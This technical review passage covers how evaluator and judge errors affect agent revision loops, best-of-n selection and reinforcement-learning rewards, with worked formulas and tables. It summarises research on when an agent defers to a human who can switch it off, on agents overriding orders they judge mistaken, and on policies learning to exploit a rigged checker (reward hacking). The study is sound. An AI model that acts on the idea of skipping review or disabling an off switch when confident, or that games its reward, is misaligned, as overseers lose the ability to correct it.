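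The same count should include revised answers, because the judge can accept a revision that is wrong. In one school maths problem that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent's first answer, $75, was correct, but only four of eight verdicts accepted it. The reviser saw a copy of the problem in which the researchers had changed a charge every 10 minutes to one every 17 minutes. It produced $40, and six of eight verdicts accepted that, even though the judge had the original problem. In this set of 500 problems, the loop turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of cases. A majority of verdicts accepted 24% of these harmful revisions.

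### When the judge is too weak to guide revisions

When J is near 0, the judge's verdicts barely change the belief that an answer is right. A Llama 3 8B judge in the same paper accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.03. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so it would take 26 independent acceptances to raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.8.

A weak judge's error rates are also hard to estimate without labels. Wu and colleagues estimated them from how votes cluster. If right answers usually get seven votes out of eight and wrong ones get three, a program can separate the two groups without knowing which answers are right, but it can't if both groups get about three votes. The Llama judge's actual false rejection rate was 61%, and the estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 answers to 8% with 300.

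The share of right answers fell from 80.3% without any revision to 22.3% under the stopping rule. Because false rejections were supposedly rare, the program treated every rejection as strong evidence of an error, and the agent kept revising right answers. The paper's appendix attributes the drop to too high a belief that the answers were right, but that would have stopped the revisions.

For such cases, the paper proposes a fallback that needs no estimates. The agent replaces its current best answer only if a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. The table shows the share of correct answers under each policy.

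| Task and model | J | No revision | Five revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5 3B, altered problem | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Maths, Mistral 7B, altered problem | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Maths, Llama 3 8B, altered problem | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
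| Single tool calls, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The paper's headline result is that the stopping rule beat five forced revisions by 60.6 points, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers had given the reviser a corrupted problem. The rule beat making no revisions by 2.2 points, which could be chance. In the test where the researchers altered nothing, five revisions beat the rule. The experiments show that the rule can prevent a lot of harm, but they give little evidence that it improves answers more than simpler policies do.

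The last row shows that a low J does not always lead to bad decisions. The average answer in that row had an 81% chance of being right and the threshold was only 0.19, so even a badly wrong belief usually led to the right decision. Weak judges are most dangerous when the belief is close to the threshold, although the Llama judge failed even with a wide margin.

With the running judge and independent votes, the fallback would block nearly every revision that made a right answer wrong, but it would adopt only about 39% of those that corrected a wrong answer. The researchers chose the margin of five by replaying the same data, so the fallback may do slightly worse on other data.

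A developer should use labelled answers to check whether J is low, because an estimate made without labels fails when J is low. If right and wrong answers get about the same number of votes, she should keep the first answer unless a test or a person finds a specific fault.

### Loops that made answers worse

A revision loop can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, not just on artificially altered maths problems. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, judge their own answers, and use the verdicts to revise over five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%.

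The models judged their own answers poorly. They accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and the published averages imply a J of about 0.11. Self-preference contributed, since every model accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors. Of the answers that were initially wrong, 67% to 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong after five rounds and accepted by the model. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

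Accuracy fell by 2.6 points despite those corrections, so the loop must have changed roughly 8% to 15% of the initially right answers to wrong ones. Using these figures as rough values for α and β gives a threshold between 0.15 and 0.3. The average answer already had a 41% chance of being right, so the models would have done better to keep their first answers.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a model could catch its errors by answering the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Agreement between the two answers was therefore weak evidence that they were right.

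A narrower check worked better. When a new answer differs from the first, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on. The same model then examines the image in a new conversation, with both answers hidden, and records its observation. The first answer stays accepted only if this observation supports it. With this check, the share of initially wrong answers that the model accepted at any point fell from 88% to 43%. Final accuracy was 41.27%, almost the same as at the start. Revision no longer lowered accuracy, but the models still couldn't fix most of the errors the check exposed.

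Luo and colleagues' agents gained 25 points from revising, while these models' scores fell, most likely because the feedback was different. A command-line agent can run its program and read an error message that points to the fault, whereas a model that misread an image can only look at the same image again. Among the agents that Luo and colleagues trained, revisions turned a correct solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of runs.

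### Misleading results from tools

Feedback from tools can be wrong too. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that required several searches of Wikipedia-like pages, changing only what the searches returned. The agent got the right pages, no information, or pages that didn't match its search. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of the agent's answer match the reference answer.

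| Model | No information | Correct pages | Wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

Wrong pages were much worse than none. Qwen scored only 9.5 even when the wrong pages were about related subjects, as they might be with a real search engine. But a single bad result does limited damage if the agent can still get good ones. When only the first search went wrong and later ones worked, Qwen scored 39.1.

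The agents may not have believed the wrong pages. With wrong pages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out of steps. If so, the problem was a failure to stop. An agent that stopped searching and answered from memory might have scored close to 52.7.

Warning the agents that search results might be unreliable helped only a little. When 30% to 70% of the results were wrong, the warning raised Qwen's score by 3 to 6 points and Llama's by 1 to 5. Qwen's runs with more hedging at the first step failed more often, so expressions of doubt were not a sign of caution.

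The researchers also tried running each search twice and discarding the results if the two didn't match. With 70% of results corrupted, this filter removed every corrupted result, yet Qwen's success rate rose only 6 points and Llama's fell 5. When the filter removed a result, the agent had to rely on what it already knew. At that level of corruption, the filter raised success by 50 points on questions Qwen could answer without any information and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers sorted the questions by whether Qwen had happened to answer them correctly without information. Still, rejecting bad feedback clearly helps most when the agent has something better to rely on.

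A developer can copy the experiment's most useful control by running her agent once with the tool's results withheld. If the agent scores lower with the feedback than it did without it, it should ignore the feedback.

### Checking an action before it happens

Some actions can't be undone, such as refunding the wrong purchase, so a critic has to check them before the agent acts. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that reads each action an agent proposes and either lets it proceed or returns it with reasons. The critic has only the information available to the agent at that point.

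The researchers trained both the agent and the critic on retail tasks, and adding the critic had mixed results. With the larger agent, success rose from 9.5% to 20.5% on airline tasks and from 30.6% to 38.9% on telecom tasks, stayed at about 30% on retail tasks, and fell from 37.5% to 32.5% on telehealth tasks. With the smaller agent, the share of retail tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 16.5% to 9.6%. The telecom and telehealth sets have only 18 and 20 tasks, so the changes there could be due to chance. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a critic helps in a new domain just because it checks every action.

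### Deferring to a person who can be wrong

The last check on an important action is often a person, who also makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent that wants to serve a person would let that person stop it. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person, but has a probability for each possible value.

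If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones, as the agent would if it knew which were which. This holds even if the agent is 99% sure the action is good.

If the person makes mistakes, waiting has a cost as well as a benefit. For an agent whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper proves that the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

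σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess, and s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is the value of the person's knowledge, and the second is what the agent would lose on average if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is best when the agent is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the action's true value.

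The same result takes a simpler form when an action is either good, with a gain of G, or bad, with a loss of L. If the agent's probability that the action is good is p, and acting is better than doing nothing, the gain from waiting is

J × p × (1 − p) × (G + L) − (p × G − (1 − p) × L) × c,

where J is the person's discrimination between good and bad actions. Suppose a good patch is worth $10, a bad one costs $30, and a reviewer is right 90% of the time about both, for a J of 0.8. The table leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

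| Agent's probability that the patch is good | Release at once | Let the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | −$9.20 | $3.24 |
| 0.90 | $6.00 | $7.80 |
| 0.99 | $9.60 | $8.88 |

Once the probability that the patch is good passes 0.964, the agent does better to apply it without asking the reviewer, because it would lose more from the good patches she blocks by mistake than it would gain from the bad ones she catches. Below 0.25, discarding the patch is better than asking. If the reviewer's J is 0, waiting for her answer is never worthwhile, however uncertain the agent is.

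An agent that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, arguing that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, for several models of imperfect human decisions, that an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

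The result depends on the agent's probability being accurate. Suppose an agent treats a pass from its own checks as 97% reliable when the true figure is about 52%, as it was for Luo and colleagues' agents. It would calculate that it should release the patch at once and would lose $9.20 per patch on average, whereas asking the reviewer would have gained $3.24. The developer should therefore use measured accuracy to set the threshold at which the agent may act alone.

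Programming the agent to be less sure than the evidence warrants makes it more willing to wait, but in the paper's simulations this also made the agent less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The model also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the person is the only source of information about the action's value. If the agent could learn this in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

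### When the agent's model of the person is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two agents that each receive many orders from one person in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). The obedient one carries out every order. The other uses past orders to estimate what the person cares about, then does whatever scores best on that estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

Suppose one agent obeys each order a person gives, while another uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants and acts on that. If the second agent has the right model of the person and makes the best use of it, it provably does at least as well on average as the first, and strictly better if the person ever makes mistakes. Each order is an imperfect sign of what the person wants, so 50 orders together can reveal more than the latest one, much as averaging several noisy measurements gives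 a better estimate. The second agent gains from this only if it sometimes disobeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the agent can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn.

The agent's model of the person may be wrong. Suppose a purchasing agent assumes that its user cares only about price and delivery time. When she orders a more expensive item to avoid a supplier with poor labour practices, the agent treats the order as a mistake and "corrects" it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, an agent whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An agent whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to give the agent too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

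The paper also proposes a test for whether a model leaves something out. For a trial period, the agent obeys every order. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. A model with enough considerations can explain almost any single order, so if many orders remain unexplained, the model is probably missing something and the agent should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this reduced the losses of agents with incomplete models and did not increase the losses of the others after the trial.

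The simulated people chose among ten actions and made random mistakes, which became rarer as the stakes rose. Real reviewers also make systematic mistakes, and an agent that learns from their orders could take these for preferences. The test wouldn't catch this, because the agent would have an explanation for the mistakes.

Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should err on the side of obedience for now. A developer who wants to give an agent more freedom can adapt their trial period by having the agent follow every correction but record when it would have refused. She later compares those cases with the actual results. If the agent was usually right, she can let it challenge similar corrections. The person should still be able to insist, because a machine that refuses an order may be wrong, as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*.

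## Using scores to choose among several outputs

An agent can attempt a task several times and submit the attempt that an evaluator scores highest, instead of revising one answer. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of five is correct is 83%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that this chance keeps rising as a model makes more attempts, but that the usual ways of picking an answer don't improve as quickly. In one example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of maths problems, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

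### Why overall correlation misleads

A judge's scores can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones without showing which answer to a task is best. Suppose four answers to an easy question are all good, four answers to a hard one are all poor, and a judge gives each good answer 90 and each poor one 40. Its scores follow quality almost perfectly across the eight answers. But they can't help an agent choose among answers to the same question, because those answers all have the same score.

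*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. A GPT-5 judge scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from its four scores, for both the judge and the reference, and found a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

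The gap is sometimes smaller. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a judge of software patches had an AUROC of 0.79 across all patches and 0.75 among patches for the same task.

### Recovery

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − average quality of all candidates) / (quality of the best candidates − average quality of all candidates).

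Picking at random gives a recovery of 0% and always picking the best gives 100%. In one of the paper's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Their average is about 0.74, so the most a judge can gain over picking at random is about 0.16. If the judge gives all four the same score, the software picks at random and recovery is 0%. If the judge ties the best two answers ahead of the others, the expected quality is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. A judge that always picked the 0.70 answer would have −27% recovery, which is worse than not using a judge.

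On the 5,000 prompts, recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when random picks would manage about 25%.

If scores and qualities follow normal distributions and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, because only that fraction of the top-scoring answer's lead in score reflects better quality. Five real judges came close to this rule on a sample of 500 prompts, with within-prompt correlations of 0.23 to 0.70 and recoveries of 19% to 69%. Landesberg's table of targets lists a correlation of 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but the GPT-5 judge recovered less than 25% with a correlation of 0.27, so the simple rule is a safer guide.

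Recovery also depends on the candidates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's candidates, the same judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the other candidates.

The measure works for agents too. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. Their judge reached 86.5%, recovering 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, they chose among one attempt from each of three models. The judge's picks succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for an average attempt and 84.4% for perfect selection, so the judge recovered 25% of the possible gain. However, using only the best of the three models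 would have reached 76.8%, so running the other two models and a judge added 1.4 points.

### Tied scores

Landesberg's judge could have used any whole number up to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and two or more answers nearly always tied for the top score.

Kwok and colleagues avoid ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, it will usually print 4, but its expected score is 4.4. They tested this on two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct, and had the judge score each 100 times.

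| Score used | Correct attempt ahead | Tied | Wrong attempt ahead | Correct picks if ties are broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

The average benefit was smaller. Across Terminal-Bench, a finer scale raised the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

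If the provider hides the probabilities, a developer can average several scores for each answer. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But the judge's share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so it must have broken many of those ties the wrong way. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave most of the benefit with fewer than half the calls.

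### Scoring singly or comparing pairs

A judge that compares two answers side by side can detect a difference too small to change either score. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. When the judge scored the answers separately, it tied 59.8% of the pairs and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain. Comparing them directly reduced ties to 3.9% and raised the recovered gain to 61.2%. On pairs where the separate scores were equal but one answer was better, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time.

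The 61.2% applies to choosing between two answers, and it doesn't carry over to four. With two candidates, one comparison settles the choice. Four candidates make six pairs, and a few wrong verdicts can put a weaker answer on top. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which were easy to get right. Landesberg's tests with four candidates gave conflicting results:

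| Test | Recovery, scored singly | Recovery, compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, GPT-5, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Four candidates, some pairs compared, GPT-5, 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Four candidates, all six pairs compared, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four candidates, all six pairs compared, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The test on 3,741 prompts is large, but almost none of them had all six comparisons. The two complete tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its usual 21% that those 40 prompts can't be typical. They still show that comparing pairs can make selection worse while using more than twice as many tokens. A developer with more than two candidates should try both methods on her own tasks.

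The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 190 for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues use a tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Each candidate is presented first in one comparison and second in the other, so order bias tends to cancel out. The leaders then face every other candidate. With three leaders, 20 candidates need 74 comparisons.

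### The limit on resampling

An agent can also keep trying until the judge accepts an attempt. If each attempt has a 0.30 chance of being correct, the one accepted by the judge in the running example has a 0.49 chance, no matter how many it rejected first.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the exact success rate after up to N attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the rate is

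(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

For this judge, a is 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27, and s is 0.55.

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | The accepted attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 39% |
| 3 | 66% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% |

More attempts make the judge more likely to accept something, but they don't make an acceptance more reliable. With only one attempt, the judge lowers the success rate, because the agent submits nothing when the judge rejects correct work. In that paper, filtering single attempts by real software agents also cut the success rate, from 32.5% to 25.1%.

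Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that wrong acceptances impose such a limit whatever the budget. The limit depends on the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for correct attempts to its rate for wrong ones, which is 2.25 here. A judge that accepted 45% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones would have the same limit but take longer to reach it. To raise the limit to 90%, the judge would have to accept correct attempts at 21 times the rate of wrong ones, for example by accepting 90% of correct attempts and 4.3% of wrong ones.

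The limit of 49% is also a best case, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of attempts at half the tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is still 30%, but resampling can reach only 39%, because on the impossible tasks the agent keeps trying until the judge accepts a wrong answer.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tasks, using a short test suite as the evaluator and a much longer one as the reference. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed the short suite on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Some weak models, even with unlimited attempts, could not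 match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, whereas *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that wrong programs passed more often when they came from stronger models. Both can be true because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even if a larger share of them pass. On one set of tasks, tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

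### Stricter pass marks and more judges

A judge that gives scores, not just verdicts, can do better if the developer raises the pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as attempts increase, best-of-n and resampling approach the same limit in accuracy, which depends on how reliable the judge's highest scores are. For the same average number of attempts, resampling does at least as well as best-of-n if a higher score is always better evidence of a correct answer.

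Results with only a few attempts are weak evidence about this limit, because they depend mostly on whether the judge can weed out obviously bad answers. On a set of school maths problems, a small and a large Qwen judge did equally well with few attempts, but their performance diverged as the number of attempts rose. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from the first few attempts are compatible with almost any eventual accuracy.

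More attempts can even lower accuracy when wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the number of attempts at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one. For normally distributed scores, it is roughly

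exp( (m_c − m_w)² / (2 × (s_w − s_c)²) ),

where m_c and m_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and s_c and s_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer beats a wrong one 71% of the time, yet the wrong answers catch up at about seven attempts. A few wrong answers that the judge badly overrates are enough to cause this.

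Adding judges may not raise the limit, because judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on those problems, but it raised success by up to 4.8 points on a set of hard science questions.

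### Choosing among revisions of an agent

The candidates can also be versions of the agent itself. An automatic loop might write several new system prompts, run each on a set of tasks, and keep the prompt whose runs the judge accepts most often. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* tested this on airline customer-service tasks. It defines verifier strength as the correlation between an evaluator's pass-or-fail verdicts and those of a trusted reference. A perfect evaluator has a strength of 1, and one that always gives the same verdict has a strength of 0. The judge in the running example has a strength of 0.46.

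The study's language-model judge had a strength of 0.70, but the 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00. It made 12 errors in 80 runs, all on three tasks that it misjudged on every run.

To test how much an evaluator's strength matters, the researchers simulated weaker evaluators choosing among eight versions of the agent by randomly reversing the reference's verdicts. As strength fell from 1 to 0, the loss from choosing a worse version rose from 0 to 6.7 percentage points on new tasks, though this trend could be due to chance. Even a random choice would lose only 6.9 points on average, because that was the gap between the average version and the one a perfect evaluator would choose.

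The study had only 20 test tasks. Each version attempted every task four times, but the four runs usually had the same result, so each version's success rate was uncertain by about ±24 percentage points. The difference between succeeding on 60% and 50% of the tasks is two tasks, and a different set of 20 could easily reverse it. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 220 tasks to confirm the trend, which would reduce the uncertainty to about ±7 points.

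The simulation probably understates the danger of a weak judge. Its random reversals largely cancel out over the 60 runs used to score each version, and the loss was only 0.3 points at a strength of 0.6. A real judge's errors may consistently favour one version, such as one whose prompt makes the agent sound more confident.

The winning version's score is also likely to be too high, because the highest of several uncertain scores is usually high partly by luck. If eight equally good versions were scored with independent uncertainties of ±24 points, the highest score would be about 17 points too high on average. In the study, the chosen version scored 20 points higher on the tasks used for choosing than on new ones, though this gap could also be due to chance. Before deciding whether to release the winner, a developer should score it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

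### What to measure before selecting

A developer can find out whether selection is worthwhile with a trial on labelled tasks:

1. **Use the real candidates.** Have the agent make the planned number of attempts at each task, and label all of them. Attempts by one agent can be hard to tell apart. In a pilot by Landesberg with four answers from one model, overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%, though it had only 24 prompts.
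2. **Calculate recovery.** Compare the judge's picks with the average attempt and the best attempt. If the best is hardly better than the average, no judge can help much.
3. **Count ties for first place.** If they are common, try expected scores or direct comparisons, and check that recovery rises as well as that ties fall.
4. **Test whether the judge responds to quality.** An automatic evaluator of training data in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* gave the same score at every level of the fault it was meant to detect in 9 of 37 configurations, without reporting an error. Removing the relevant information from the input and checking that the score changes would expose this.
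5. **Try cheaper alternatives.** When answers are short enough to match, a majority vote among the attempts needs no judge. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, no judge beat the vote once the vote was right more than about 87% of the time. One judge was more accurate when it answered the questions itself than when it chose among the candidates.

The trial needs a fair number of tasks. When Landesberg estimated recovery using labels for about 500 prompts, the 95% interval was 17% to 29%. With 100 prompts, the interval would be roughly ±13 points, which is narrow enough to distinguish a recovery of 20% from one of 60%, but not from one of 30%.

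## Using an evaluator's scores as a training reward

Training uses a judge's scores thousands of times, and each round makes the agent more likely to write whatever scored well, whereas selecting among outputs uses the scores once and doesn't change the agent. Some of the judge's errors only slow the agent's progress, but others train it to produce bad work.

### How random errors slow learning

Suppose an evaluator gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, and its errors are random. A wrong answer then earns the false acceptance rate on average, and a correct one earns 1 minus the false rejection rate. One formula covers both, with c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

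expected reward = false acceptance rate + J × c.

For the judge in the running example, this is 0.4 for a wrong answer and 0.9 for a correct one.

The training program then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share S of the group's answers are correct, that average is the false acceptance rate plus J × S, and the subtraction leaves

J × (c − S).

The false acceptance rate cancels out. A perfect evaluator would leave c − S, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. When 30% of answers are correct, a perfect evaluator gives correct answers +0.7 and wrong ones −0.3, while the judge in the running example gives them +0.35 and −0.15. If J is 0, there is no learning signal, and if J is negative, the signs reverse and training makes correct answers less likely.

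The common method also divides by the spread of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap between correct and wrong answers is then J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap is about 1.0 for the running judge and 2.2 for a perfect one, so the policy learns at a little under half speed. From this they derive how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training:

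rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as J is positive, p keeps falling towards 0, so random errors delay good performance without preventing it. Progress is also very slow when p is close to 1, because the policy then writes almost no correct answers to reinforce.

### How well the theory holds up

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with random errors in the rewards. The model's accuracy rose when correct solutions were rewarded at a higher rate than incorrect ones (positive J) and fell when they were rewarded at a lower rate (negative J).

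Ang Lv's team, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for training with correct rewards. When the team reversed the rewards on half the questions, so that J was 0, the model learned nothing.

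Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) explain in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that errors do fairly little damage when they reverse the rewards for every answer to a question. The training signal from that group of answers becomes its exact negative, so if 40% of groups are reversed and 60% are correct, a fifth of the original signal remains. Separate errors within a group do more damage because they scramble the comparison between its answers. In tests on short Python problems with 10% of results reversed, Qwen3 8B's best score fell by less than 1 point when the errors affected whole groups and by about 4 points when they affected individual answers or test results. Some of these figures come from only two runs.

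The theory has at least three limits. First, some models tolerate much less evaluator error than it predicts. In the same maths experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

Second, the claim of full recovery assumes unlimited training, and a policy needs roughly twice as many steps when J is half as large. Developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, and many add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with both restrictions in which random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Another setting may have caused part of that loss, because changing it recovered about 6 points.

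The third limit is that some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had seen the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. A gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator works, and a developer who wants to credit the evaluator should also train with random rewards for comparison. Lv's result passes a similar check, because the gain disappeared when J reached 0.

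### Whether false acceptances cost more than false rejections

The two kinds of error had unequal effects in experiments that held J fixed and varied the mix, although the derivation treats them alike. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Test | J | No errors | Mainly or only false acceptances | Mainly or only false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems, Rad and colleagues | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
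| Arithmetic, Qwen3 1.7B, Egashira and colleagues | 0.5 | 85.6 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| Arithmetic, OLMo 3 7B, Egashira and colleagues | 0.5 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 80.0 |

False acceptances did more damage in the first two tests, and false rejections did more in the third. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests one reason, because σ depends on the mix of errors. When J is 0.5 and the policy is right 20% of the time, the learning signal is 1.6 times as strong with only false rejections as with only false acceptances. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the signal is 2.3 times as strong with only false acceptances. The signal is equally strong in both cases when the policy is right half the time.

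This fits both the Python test, where accuracy stayed low, and OLMo's result, where accuracy ended high. But it assumes large groups. Egashira and colleagues used groups of four, for which the predicted difference shrinks to about 5%, so something else must have contributed to OLMo's 7-point gap. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to avoid false acceptances first, but the current version of that paper says its test can't settle the matter.

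When an evaluator's errors are random, false acceptances may do more or less harm than false rejections. The better reason to worry about false acceptances is that a policy can learn to cause them.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker to pass any answer containing a certain word. Training Qwen on the checker's scores cut its accuracy on new problems from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker passed answers containing a different word instead, accuracy was 64.3%. The first word led Qwen to give arbitrary answers, but the second appeared alongside ordinary, mostly correct reasoning. Qwen therefore kept its ability to do arithmetic in the second case, though the reward provided little signal for improvement once nearly every answer earned the full amount.

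To predict which would happen, the researchers defined a phrase's conditional advantage. Take all the outputs that contain the phrase, work out the training signal that a perfect evaluator would have given each one, and average. A negative figure means that outputs with the phrase are worse than the policy's other outputs. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that always accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

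| Share of outputs with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase that accompanies bad work is dangerous mainly when it is common, because the policy tends to drop a rare one before it can spread.

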